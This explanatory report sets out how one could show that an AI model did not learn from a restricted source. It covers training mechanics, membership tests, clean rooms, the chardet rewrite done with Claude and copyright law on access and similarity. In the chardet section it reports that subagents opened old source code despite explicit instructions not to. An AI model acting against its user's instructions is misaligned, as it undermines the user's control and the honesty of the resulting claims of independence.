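# What would count as proof that an AI model did not learn from a restricted source

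## What does it mean to say that a model did not learn from a source?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes state that a model did not learn from certain material, such as a publisher's books, the answers to a test, papers on dangerous pathogens or a competitor's outputs. Outsiders usually cannot inspect what a model learned from, because companies rarely publish their training data, which can run to trillions of words, and the finished model contains no list of what went into it. Software engineering, copyright law, cryptography and statistics all have methods relevant to such a denial, but they test different things, partly because the denial can mean different things. This report uses *restricted source*, or S, for the material that the developer says it kept out.

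### Who says it, and why

Copyright is the most familiar setting. Many publishers have sued over large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word of a text, and must show that a developer trained on their work. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that developers face the opposite task of showing that they did not use a given dataset. Companies that adopt someone else's model want the same assurance before they take on the legal risk.

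Test-makers have a different worry, that a model will be trained on their test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI wrote to measure AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can read the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. For the rest, Epoch AI's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* cites a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI will not train on them.

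When a source contains hazardous knowledge, the developer wants the model to lack that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology (useful in medicine, usable for weapons) out of the training data of models that anyone can download. The models did badly on a proxy test of biothreat knowledge but did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge.

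The last group of denials concerns *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025, press reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using OpenAI outputs to train its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek later denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. In July 2026, US officials accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of distilling the American company Anthropic's model Fable to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the charge lacked evidence.

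People who ask whether a model learned from a source want different assurances. A publisher cares whether anyone copied the book. Someone reading a FrontierMath score cares whether it reflects skill, and could accept a leaked problem that didn't affect the score. In biology, people worry about what the model can do, regardless of where it learned it.

### What training does with a document

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion of them. Training starts from random weights, takes a small batch of examples from the dataset, measures how badly the model predicts them (the *loss*), works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves the weights slightly that way. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions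 for Machine Unlearning*, write one such step roughly as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $x_1$ to $x_b$ for the examples in the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, hence the minus sign. The procedure then repeats this with the next batch, and the next. The whole loop fits in a short formula:

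$$M = A(D, r)$$

$A$ is the training procedure with all its settings, $D$ is the dataset, $r$ is the random choices (the starting weights and the order of the examples), and $M$ is the finished model.

No step of the training loop stores a document separately. Each batch shifts many weights a little, and later batches shift the same weights again, so whatever the model gained from one text is mixed into numbers that also carry everything else. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 22 for every weight. Models can still recite some passages word for word, but nobody can look up a given book in the weights. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from many friends. Each friend supplies a brick every few centimetres, so returning one friend's bricks means taking the castle apart.

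### Three claims

A denial can leave many questions unanswered. In a hypothetical case, a firm owns a confidential 400-page laboratory manual that describes, among many other things, an unusual way of drying a catalyst so that it stays active. The firm suspects that a copy leaked into the training data for another company's chemistry model. The company replies that its model never saw the manual.

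The narrowest meaning is *non-membership*, which is the claim that no part of S is in D. This claim concerns only the dataset, and it needs a rule for what counts as a part. One common rule looks for shared runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, called n-grams. If $n$ is small, the rule finds parts of the manual in nearly every chemistry dataset, because phrases like "cool to room temperature" are so common. If $n is large, it misses a lightly edited copy of the whole manual. Nor does non-membership under such a rule guarantee that a model can't complete the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reported models that completed six chosen texts, although none of the six was in the training data by the n-gram definition.

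The company might mean something stronger, that the manual had *no effect*: M is the model that training without S would have given. That hypothetical model is the *counterfactual model*. Writing $D_{-S}$ for the dataset without S, the claim is

$$M = M_{-S}, \quad \text{where } M_{-S} = A(D_{-S}, r)$$

For "no effect" to mean more than non-membership, $D_{-S}$ must exclude both the manual and anything derived from it, such as a forum post in which a former employee retells the drying method. A textbook whose author worked out the method independently stays in. If we removed only the manual's own pages, $D_{-S}$ would be identical to D whenever D did not contain the manual, so non-membership would automatically imply no effect.

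It is hard to decide how far this removal should reach. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) observes that a model might know much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia and reviews without any training on the book. Removing everything that derives from Harry Potter would mean imagining a different internet. A confidential manual with a handful of leaks is an easier case, and the counterfactual probably makes the most sense for sources like that.

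Removing S also leaves a gap in the training data. The developer could train on the remaining data and stop earlier, or keep the number of training steps the same by filling the gap with more of the remaining data. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) favors filling the gap, because otherwise a large dataset looks influential just because it is large. The choice hardly matters for 400 pages among trillions of words, but it would matter if a rival's outputs made up a tenth of the data.

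Exact equality between M and $M_{-S}$ is a harsh standard. If even one line of the manual enters one batch, the weights will differ slightly after that step, and every later step will start from a different point, even if no user could ever tell the two models apart. This is a reason to compare the models' behavior instead of their weights, which leads to the weakest of the three claims, *no dependence*, meaning that a measured capability $f$ would be about the same without S.

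$$f(M) \approx f(M_{-S})$$

For the chemistry model, $f$ could be the share of 200 questions on catalysts that it answers correctly. The company would have to say in advance how large a difference in $f$ it would accept, perhaps two percentage points. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses the same construction for a case from art. A model trained on an artist's work produces an image that resembles it, and someone asks whether training on that work caused the resemblance. Here $f$ is the probability of producing the image, and the question is what this probability would have been without the artist's work in the training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already compared training with and without an example to distinguish between what a model learns from that text and the common knowledge it would pick up anyway.

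No effect implies no dependence for every $f$, since identical models score identically. But no dependence for one $f$ does not imply no effect. For example, a model's score on questions about catalysts may not depend on the source even if its score on questions about solvents does.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the company's dataset contains the former employee's forum post but none of the manual's text. The company can truthfully assert the manual's non-membership, but the model may still recommend the firm's exact drying temperatures because of the manual.

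Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had searched the training data for the tests it meant to use and removed documents with five or more exact question-answer pairs, documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a test, and documents with a *canary*, a random string that test-makers plant so that others can find the text and leave it out. Rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, got through these filters. On one AIME question, the model's working ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but next to it the model wrote 237, the right answer. (The model had subtracted 1 too many; the correct fraction, 27,904/32,768, reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237.) Anthropic took the jump as a sign of memorization. The example is slightly impure because some official solutions also got through the filters, so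 non-membership was false as well.

Suppose instead that the company trained on both the manual and a licensed textbook that explains the same drying method. A model trained without the manual would answer the 200 questions about as well. The claim of no dependence is therefore true, but the claim of non-membership is false, and the firm's complaint that somebody copied its manual is still valid.

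CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, provides a real example. According to *Section 6*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, most of the test's question-answer pairs were in the training data. The model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on new variants. This is decent evidence that it didn't rely on remembered answers, which would probably have helped less with the variants. It is weaker evidence that the model didn't benefit from having seen the charts in training, because practice on the original questions could also have helped with the variants.

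A document can even be in the dataset and have no effect at all, if training stops before any batch draws it.

DeepSeek's denial mixes the claims, denying intent while conceding some membership. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company states that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the late phase of that training. It adds that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but thought that replications by other laboratories made it likely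 that DeepSeek's method did not need them. This argument for no dependence would hold even if OpenAI examples were found in the data. It shows that the method can work without such examples, which is slightly weaker than showing that R1 acquired its abilities without them.

### Why the denial is hard to prove

If the firm finds one page of its manual in D, non-membership is false. To prove non-membership, the company would have to account for all of D and then show that D is the data the training procedure actually used.

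One cannot tell from a model's weights whether it learned from a source, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Thudi and colleagues showed in experiments that a developer could falsify the record of a training run by replacing batches with others that produce nearly the same weight updates. They concluded that even a full record cannot formally prove that a data point was not used, and that an auditor can only check whether the developer followed a particular procedure. However, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect existing versions of this forgery, because the substituted batches do not reproduce the updates closely enough.

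Another problem with no effect and no dependence is that both require comparing M with a model that nobody has trained. Training a large model again to settle an argument is usually too expensive, so researchers have to estimate what that other model would have been like.

### Three senses of proof

People who ask for proof may have a mathematical, a statistical or a legal standard in mind.

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Cryptography can provide such proofs about training records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the developer produce a chain of records that it can add to but not rewrite, so that a verifier can check that the run had no undeclared updates and did not include a given sample. If the assumptions hold, this leaves no doubt about that sample, but it covers no others, so a certificate that excludes the manual's pages does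 not exclude the forum post.

Statistical evidence comes with an error rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers an author who wants to show that a model trained on her work. She needs a test result that would be unlikely if the model had not trained on it. To know how unlikely, she would need otherwise identical models trained without her work. Unsuitable comparison texts can also make a test give false results. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a test wrongly classed 13 scientific papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials because the comparison texts were posts from a question-and-answer site.

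A developer who denies use must instead show a result that would be unlikely if the model *had* trained on S. Failing to detect use does not do this, as Shetty and colleagues stress. Suppose a test flags 5% of models that never trained on the manual and 10% of those that did (the second figure is the test's *power*), and the chemistry model passes. Because 95% of models that never trained on the manual would pass, as would 90% of those that did, someone who initially put the chance that the model had not trained on it at 50% should now put it at about 51%. If the test's power were 99%, the same pass would raise that chance to about 99%.

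A court weighs whatever evidence the parties bring, which can include training logs, test results, emails and an engineer's testimony about who could open which folder. The law sets how certain the court must be. In most civil cases in common-law countries, a fact has to be more likely than not, and in criminal cases the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence can therefore be enough for a court even if it would never satisfy a cryptographer. A court also cannot leave the question open. If the firm sues and neither side can show what was in D, the burden of proof determines which side loses.

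## How does a clean room show independence, and can a language model work in one?

Long before language models existed, engineers had to prove that they had not learned from a particular source. A product compatible with a rival's has to behave the same way, so the two may also look alike inside, and the rival will suspect copying. A company can answer that suspicion by using a *clean room*, in which the people who build the new product never see the original and work only from a vetted description of what it does.

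### The procedure, and what each step is evidence of

The usual example is the BIOS of the IBM PC. A BIOS is the small program that starts a computer and gives other software a standard way to use the keyboard, screen and disks. Software written for IBM's machine relied on its BIOS, so a rival computer could run that software only if its own BIOS responded to the same calls in the same way. IBM had printed the source code of its BIOS, a program of about 8 kilobytes, in a technical manual. Some manufacturers copied it, and IBM pursued them for copyright infringement. According to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, the Boston company Phoenix Technologies spent 1983 and the first months of 1984 writing a compatible BIOS that it could license to others, and expected IBM to sue.

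Phoenix first had some of its engineers read IBM's listings. These engineers then counted as contaminated and could not write any of the new code. Instead, they wrote a specification of what a BIOS has to do. An entry might specify that when a program makes a certain call and supplies a character, the BIOS must show the character at the cursor and move the cursor one place to the right. It would leave out how IBM's code did this.

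In the standard procedure, a lawyer then reads the specification and removes anything that copyright protects, such as code or comments copied from the original. The rest goes to a second team that has had no contact with the original. Phoenix picked a programmer (accounts differ on whether there was one or several) who had never read IBM's manual and whose experience was with the Texas Instruments TMS9900 chip, not the Intel chips that IBM used. If the second team finds a gap in the specification, it sends the first team a written question, and the first team replies with more specification or a test. Phoenix recorded these exchanges. It introduced the finished BIOS in May 1984.

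The second team's isolation is evidence that its members never saw the original code, and people can't copy a text they have never seen. The odd choice of a Texas Instruments programmer made this more believable, because such a person was less likely to have come across IBM's code in an earlier job. If the company keeps the specification, a critic can read everything the builders learned about the original. The lawyer's review is evidence that the specification described functions and contained none of IBM's code. The log is evidence that people followed the procedure, and without it the company could only assert that they did.

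Code written in a clean room can resemble the original without being copied from it. motd.co's *phoenix technologies cloning the ibm pc bios* (2013) concludes that nothing Phoenix's programmers wrote could have come from IBM's code, "no matter how closely the two matched." That is a bit too strong, because a careless specification could have carried some of IBM's code across, or a programmer could have read the manual at home. But it is right about the kind of evidence Phoenix had. Phoenix could point to how its people had worked, so a few matching passages would not have defeated its case.

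The procedure also doesn't show that the original had no effect. IBM's BIOS determined almost everything that Phoenix's BIOS does, as Phoenix intended. Of the three claims, a clean room comes closest to supporting non-membership, and only for the text of the original. This suits a publisher who objects to the copying of a book, but it would be useless for hazardous biology, where a clear specification of what a dangerous procedure does, and in what order, would itself be the hazard, even if it contained no sentence from the original paper.

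### The same steps in model training

Suppose the chemistry company wanted to treat its training run as a clean room with respect to the confidential manual. The model would be the second team, and the training data would be everything that team is given.

To isolate the model from the manual, the company would screen its sources of training data and exclude any website, archive or data supplier that might hold a copy. A record of these decisions is evidence that the manual had no obvious route into the training set. It is weaker than the evidence about Phoenix's programmer, who could testify about what he had read, because a web archive can contain a leaked copy that nobody at the company knows about.

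Filtering corresponds to the lawyer's review, because it removes pieces of S from material that the company has otherwise admitted. But a lawyer reads the whole specification and uses judgment, while a filter applies a fixed rule to trillions of words. Rephrased competition questions got past such rules and into Claude Opus 4.5's training data. The lawyer deliberately stops the wording and lets the function through, and a filter that looks for shared runs of words does the same by accident. That may be roughly right for a copyright dispute, but it fails the firm with the manual, because it lets through the secret drying method and removes wording the firm hardly cares about.

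Separation of staff applies quite directly to language models. Somebody has to know the manual to write a filter for it, just as somebody at Phoenix had to read IBM's listings. That person should hand over the filter and have no part in choosing training data, writing practice problems or grading the model's answers. For FrontierMath, separation would mean that nobody at OpenAI who can read the solutions works on the data for the models that will take the test. A list of who could open which files is evidence of this separation. A promise not to train on the problems is much weaker evidence, because people who have read the solutions could keep it and still use what they remember when they prepare other training data.

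Finally, the log of exchanges corresponds to a record of which data the training procedure used, who changed the filters, and when they changed them. Cryptographers have worked on making such records hard to falsify.

In one respect a model is a better candidate for the second team than any human, because it starts from random weights and so contains nothing learned from any text. But it is then trained on more text than a programmer could read in many lifetimes, and nobody can say exactly what that text included.

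That last fact causes trouble now that people ask language models to rewrite existing programs and then describe the results as independent of the originals. The best-documented attempt is a rewrite of chardet, a Python library.

### The chardet rewrite

Chardet guesses which character encoding a file uses, the rule that turns its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla's C++ code to Python. It inherited the LGPL, a license that lets anyone change the code but requires them to release the changed version under the same license. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted to drop the license, which had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. The old design had also become slow.

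In early March 2026 he released chardet 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Anthropic's Claude in five days. He released it under the MIT license, which allows people to do nearly anything with the code. Many programmers noticed the release, since chardet gets more than 130 million downloads a month.

Pilgrim objected almost at once, arguing that a modified version of LGPL code must stay under the LGPL (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). He said that calling version 7 a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code and were not working in a clean room. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

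Blanchard agreed that he had worked on the old code for more than a decade and that the strict separation of a clean room "did not exist here." But he called the clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself." The end is new code that does not derive from the old, and he said he could show this directly by measuring how similar the two versions were. He later published the transcripts of all his sessions with Claude and an account of every time Claude had opened old code.

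He typed a list of requirements on his phone (the same public functions as before, high accuracy, speed, and nothing based on GPL or LGPL code) and turned it into a design document. He started from an empty repository and explicitly told Claude not to use GPL or LGPL source or look at the existing chardet code. Claude Code, the program through which Claude opens files and runs commands, needed his approval to run any command except those of git, a tool for tracking versions of code.

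In terms of the Phoenix procedure, Blanchard was the engineer who had studied the original, and Claude was the second team. Every clean room has a specification writer who knows the old code, so Blanchard's knowledge was not a problem. But the project departed from the procedure in three ways. Blanchard did not withdraw after handing over the specification, and by his own account he reviewed, tested and revised every piece of the result. He describes no third party who vetted the specification. Claude also had some knowledge of the original, as did some of its *subagents*, the additional copies of the model that it starts to handle side tasks.

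The log of old code looks like this:

| Date (2026) | Old material | Who initiated it | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The folder with the old repository | A subagent | Nothing, because Blanchard refused both requests |
| 25 February, two sessions | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Which languages use which encodings, and character substitutions |
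| 26 February | `__init__.py` from two old versions | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a speed comparison | Names and types of parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py`, in full | Subagents | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names, default settings |

Blanchard's summary mentions three sessions in which subagents read old code despite his instructions, but his log lists five in which old code reached Claude, three of them at his own request. His first public reply had suggested even less contact, describing an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree." Willison noticed from the published plans that Claude had consulted `charsets.py`. None of this suggests bad faith, and few people would have published as much. But it shows why people running a clean room keep a log as they work instead of relying on memory, even when they are honest.

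The last session in the table is the most serious. Claude had all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` in its context while writing code, including parts of the design that came from Mozilla, such as the logic that runs the individual detectors and compares their scores. Blanchard offers two defenses. The first is that he wrote most of the file himself (510 lines, against 32 by Pilgrim). That may help him with the copyright, since people can relicense their own work, but it has no bearing on whether the new code is independent of the old. The second defense, which is stronger, is that he had already committed the whole detection engine two days earlier, and this session dealt only with compatibility with old settings. If the dates are right, the file could not have influenced the engine as it stood at that point, which no comparison of the finished programs could have shown.

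According to the log, Claude never opened the core of the old program during the rewrite. The core includes the files for individual encodings, the language models and the frequency tables.

### Material in the prompt and material in the training data

"Never opened" here means only that the text was never in the model's *prompt*, the input from which it produces its next words. For a coding agent, the prompt includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands. When a text is in the prompt, the model has the exact text available and can easily copy it. A text that was never opened may still have been in the training data, in which case the model may or may not be able to reproduce it.

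Phoenix's clean room excluded programmers who had the original code open as they worked and those who had read it years before. For a language model, the first corresponds to having the code in the prompt and the second to having trained on it. Blanchard's log deals only with the prompt, a distinction he makes himself, and he argues that the prompt carries the higher risk of word-for-word copying, which seems right.

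To find out what Claude knew from training, he asked it to describe chardet in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. The old chardet ran many detectors called probers, one for each encoding or family of encodings. Some used a *state machine*, a table that follows a file's bytes one at a time and rules out an encoding as soon as an impossible sequence appears. Claude explained how these tables worked, traced two bytes through three of them, and explained how the program used character frequencies to choose between the remaining encodings.

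It also got the family tree of the probers wrong, left several of them out and gave an incorrect formula for the confidence score of the UTF-8 encoding. It called three of the intermediate states ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE, but in the real code these states are just numbers.

Blanchard concludes that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but did not have a reliable copy of the code. This fairly describes that one answer, but it establishes only the minimum that the weights contain. He asked for a description of the design, and a different request, such as giving Claude the first half of a function and asking it to continue, might have brought out more.

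The answer also doesn't quite prove that the source code was in the training data. Chardet has public documentation and many people have discussed it, so a model could learn much of its design without the code. Willison thinks Claude very likely trained on the code but points out that outsiders can't confirm it. Still, it would be strange if the training data lacked such a popular open-source library, and Blanchard himself assumes it was there.

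An instruction to avoid the old code does not remove this knowledge. Blanchard expected his instructions to make copying less likely but not to rule it out. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) asked a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, about its abilities with software, and its answer included a warning that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but this one fits how training works.

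The same difficulty affects a popular method for automating a clean room. One session of a model reads the old program and writes a specification, and a second session, given only the specification, writes the new program. This adequately keeps the old program out of the second session's prompt, but both sessions run on the same weights. If the model was trained on the old program, starting a fresh session does not remove that exposure.

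So a language model can meet half of a clean room's requirements, and it does so rather well. A company can record every word that enters a model's prompt, which is more than it can do for everything a human programmer has seen. Blanchard published these prompt records for anyone to search. The other half requires a model that never trained on the original or on close retellings of it. Anyone relying on such a model would have to believe the developer's claim about its training, and the clean room was supposed to help establish that kind of claim.

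### What the similarity scores measure

With the process in this state, Blanchard's case depends on the finished code. He ran three comparisons.

The first used JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments. JPlag ignores names and formatting and reduces each program to a sequence of tokens for its structural elements, such as "start of a function" or "assignment." It then looks for runs of tokens that two programs share. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, the average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum was 1.30%.

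The average sounds impressive but means very little here. If $m$ is the number of matching tokens, and $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two programs in tokens, JPlag computes

$$\text{average} = \frac{2m}{a+b}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \frac{m}{\min(a,b)}$$

The tool found 47 matching tokens. A maximum of 1.30% therefore means that version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens, and an average of 0.04% means that the two versions together have about 235,000. Version 6.0.0 is much larger because it includes over 280,000 lines of automatically generated language models. If Blanchard had copied every token of version 7.0.0 from version 6.0.0, the average would still have been only about 3% ($2 \times 3{,}600 / 235{,}000$).

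This had already happened one release earlier. Blanchard carried the detection code over unchanged from version 5.2.0 to 6.0.0, yet the average similarity between them was only 3.30%. The maximum was 80.05%, so the maximum is the figure to look at, and 1.30% is low. The 47 tokens consist of some import statements, the setup of a command-line program, and a list of language codes whose structure happens to match a series of unrelated assignments.

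For the second comparison, Blanchard used `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line of a program. Pilgrim was credited with all 7,188 lines of version 1.0, and 1,207 of his lines remained in version 6.0.0. Version 7.0.0 had none, even when Blanchard used the setting that searches hardest for lines copied from other files. But the same command credits all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, who says he did not write the code by hand. The command tracks who put a line into the repository, and it counts a reworded line as new. The result is therefore good evidence that nobody pasted in the old text, but it shows little else.

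The third tool, Copydetect, compares programs file by file. It found an average overlap of 3.30% and a maximum of 59%. The maximum was for a three-line startup file that looks much the same in any Python package. The 10% overlap with `universaldetector.py` is more interesting. Besides some function names that Blanchard kept on purpose, the two versions share a method of counting zero bytes and a table that pairs related encodings, such as "euc-kr" with "CP949." Blanchard says that anyone would arrive at these independently. That is hard to accept for the table, because according to his own log, subagents took a table of encoding names from this same file. Copyright may not protect a table of facts like that, but Claude probably got it from the old code.

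### Low similarity when the builder knows the original

A low similarity score adds little to the evidence from isolation if the builder has never seen the original. If the builder knows the original well, a low score may mean that the new program is independent, or that somebody reworked the old one until a comparison tool could no longer detect the similarity.

Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, argues that if a language model had converted chardet from Python to Lisp, a very different language, the similarity would be low, yet most people would say that the Lisp version derived from the original. He adds that it is easy to ask a model to rewrite code in another style.

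The history of chardet contains a milder example. Version 3.0.0 was developed from version 2.3.0 in the ordinary way, with tidier names, support for Turkish and a few other changes. JPlag gave the pair an average similarity of 36.51% and a maximum of 44.49%, while neighboring releases usually scored above 80%. The score fell this far without anyone trying to hide anything, so a model instructed to restructure everything could presumably lower it much further.

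Blanchard's post reports no control experiment. One control would be to give Claude the source of version 6.0.0, ask for a rewrite that keeps the old methods but looks as different as possible, and run JPlag on the result. If this known derivative scored 40%, then version 7.0.0's score of 1.30% would be strong evidence that it is not such a rewrite. If the derivative scored 2%, the test would have almost no power to detect a thorough reworking, and a low score would be weak evidence of independence. Blanchard's table of earlier releases shows that the tools can recognize ordinary maintenance, which is a much easier task.

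Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is better evidence than the scores. A translation into Lisp would keep the old design, but version 7.0.0 has a different one. The old program fed a file's bytes to dozens of probers, each of which kept a running score, and picked the highest-scoring result. The new one sends the file through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. To judge single-byte encodings, the old program sorted pairs of characters into four grades of likelihood, whereas the new one compares the frequencies of byte pairs with a stored profile for each language. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun had said people should look beyond the text and check whether this kind of architecture survived, and according to Blanchard's description it did not.

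He also compared version 7.0.0 with encoding detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox, and found that they use similar techniques, such as ruling out encodings by invalid bytes and scoring the rest by frequency. This comparison helps show which similarities come from the problem itself. A proper clean room can supply the same kind of baseline, as it did when the chipmaker NEC had an isolated engineer write code for comparison in its dispute with Intel. The other detectors are a less reliable baseline, because IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet, and Claude may have trained on all of them.

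Even a completely new architecture can be influenced by the old program. Someone who knows which encodings the old program confused, which shortcuts failed and why it became slow can use this knowledge to choose a better design. Blanchard obviously did, and Claude may have. By a rather demanding standard, the new program is independent only if it would have been about as good had neither of them known the old one. The similarity scores don't measure this.

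Copyright law does not require that much, so the reply to Pilgrim is stronger as a legal argument than as an argument for independence. Blanchard cites the programmer known as antirez, who called the clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation." Nobody has to use one, and American courts have ruled in favor of companies that did not. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, commented later in March that he saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to stay under the LGPL. According to Willison, Fontana's reason was that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material surviving from earlier versions. Fontana added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT license himself.

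Pilgrim's argument fails if he means that exposure alone makes new code a derivative. But exposure leaves more for the other evidence to prove. Phoenix could have defended a matching passage by pointing out that its programmer had never seen IBM's code. Blanchard can't do that, so he has to explain each match separately and rely almost entirely on the absence of matches to show independence.

### ArtCraft

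In October 2026 a developer, Brandon Thomas, made a bolder claim and gave outsiders much less to examine. He announced on October 3 that he had "vibe coded" (had an AI model write, from instructions in plain language) replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. He used Claude Opus 5.5 and released the code openly under the name ArtCraft. According to Guadamuz, the project's website and code pages call the programs clean-room reimplementations. Guadamuz takes this to mean that they were built from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's software behaves, without copying its code or artwork. For example, the image editor, PhotoCraft, uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format.

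That is a plausible way to build such a program. But six days after the announcement, Guadamuz noted that outsiders did not know how much of the code Claude had produced, how much Thomas had directed it, or whether the clean-room process would stand up to scrutiny. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on September 22. If Thomas made all seven programs with it, he had eleven days, which leaves little time for one group of people to write specifications, a lawyer to read them and another group to build from them. A model may have done several of these jobs at once.

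To check the claim, an outsider would first need to know what was in the prompts. "Observing how the software behaves" could mean clicking through menus and saving test files. It could also extend to *decompilation*, turning a finished program back into something like source code, which Guadamuz notes language models can read and rewrite in another programming language. The finished product might look the same either way, but session transcripts like Blanchard's would settle much of the question.

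Adobe keeps its source code secret, so Claude is much less likely to have trained on it than on a public library like chardet, which helps Thomas's case. But the training data could still include leaked fragments, decompiled code or detailed discussions by former engineers, and only Anthropic can check.

Secrecy also means that only Adobe can compare ArtCraft with Photoshop's source, whereas anyone can run the JPlag comparison of two chardet versions that Blanchard relied on. A low similarity score wouldn't help Thomas if Adobe kept it to itself.

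The programs' shortcomings are weak evidence that they were built without Adobe's code. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are "Not Anywhere Close"* (2026) reports that the project's own roadmap rated it 45% ready for real work and 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent work away from matching Adobe. Popular AI tested the programs for *ArtCraft review* (2026) and found that many familiar commands existed but behaved differently from Adobe's, and that complicated Photoshop files often caused trouble. Somebody working from Adobe's code would probably have got the file handling right. But a hurried developer who copied some parts and guessed at others could have produced programs that look just as uneven from the outside.

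## How do courts decide whether a work was made independently, and who has to prove it?

Most people accused of copying have no record of their work comparable to the transcripts Blanchard published of the chardet rewrite. Their accusers have even less evidence, because they weren't there when the work was made. Judges and juries therefore infer copying from circumstantial evidence. The rules they use also determine who loses when that evidence is inconclusive, which could happen often with AI models.

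### Access and similarity

Copyright prohibits copying, so someone who independently writes the same song as somebody else does not infringe, even if the two songs are identical. Whoever sues therefore has to prove copying, usually without direct evidence. Judge Richard Cudahy explained the rule on independent creation in *Selle v. Gibb*, a 1984 American case.

American courts let the claimant prove copying indirectly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes model instructions that judges can read to juries. *17.17 Copying*, revised in September 2025, lets a claimant prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. *17.18 Copyright Infringement* defines access as a "reasonable opportunity" to see, hear or copy the work before the defendant's work existed. The claimant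 doesn't have to prove access if the similarity is "striking," meaning that coincidence, independent creation and a shared earlier source can't explain it.

English law works in much the same way. In *LB (Plastics) v Swish* (1979), one company owned drawings for plastic furniture drawers and a rival sold drawers that closely resembled them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the similarity and the rival's proven opportunity to know the design made a *prima facie* case, one that succeeds if nobody answers it. The rival could infringe the copyright in the drawings by copying drawers built from them. (Parliament later restricted this protection for functional objects.)

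Lord Justice Jacob later described the English practice as "rational weighing of evidence" more than a rule of law, in a judgment quoted in *Trade Secrets* (2006). If a similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, the person who says it is one should have to show it. Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid I)}$$

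Here $C$ means the defendant copied, $I$ means the defendant worked independently, and $E$ is the similarity the court observes. Evidence of access raises the first fraction on the right, which is the odds of copying before anyone compares the works. The similarity determines the second fraction, which is large if copying would produce such a resemblance and independent work rarely would. Courts don't ask juries to calculate this, but the formula explains much of what courts do.

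Suppose the chemistry model from earlier recommends the firm's exact drying temperatures. Before learning this, a judge puts the chance that the model trained on the manual, or on something derived from it, at 10%. If every model trained that way would recommend those temperatures, but only 2% of other models would, the chance rises to about 85%. If the judge had instead started at 0.1%, because nobody could name a way the manual might have leaked, the same recommendation would raise the chance to only about 5%.

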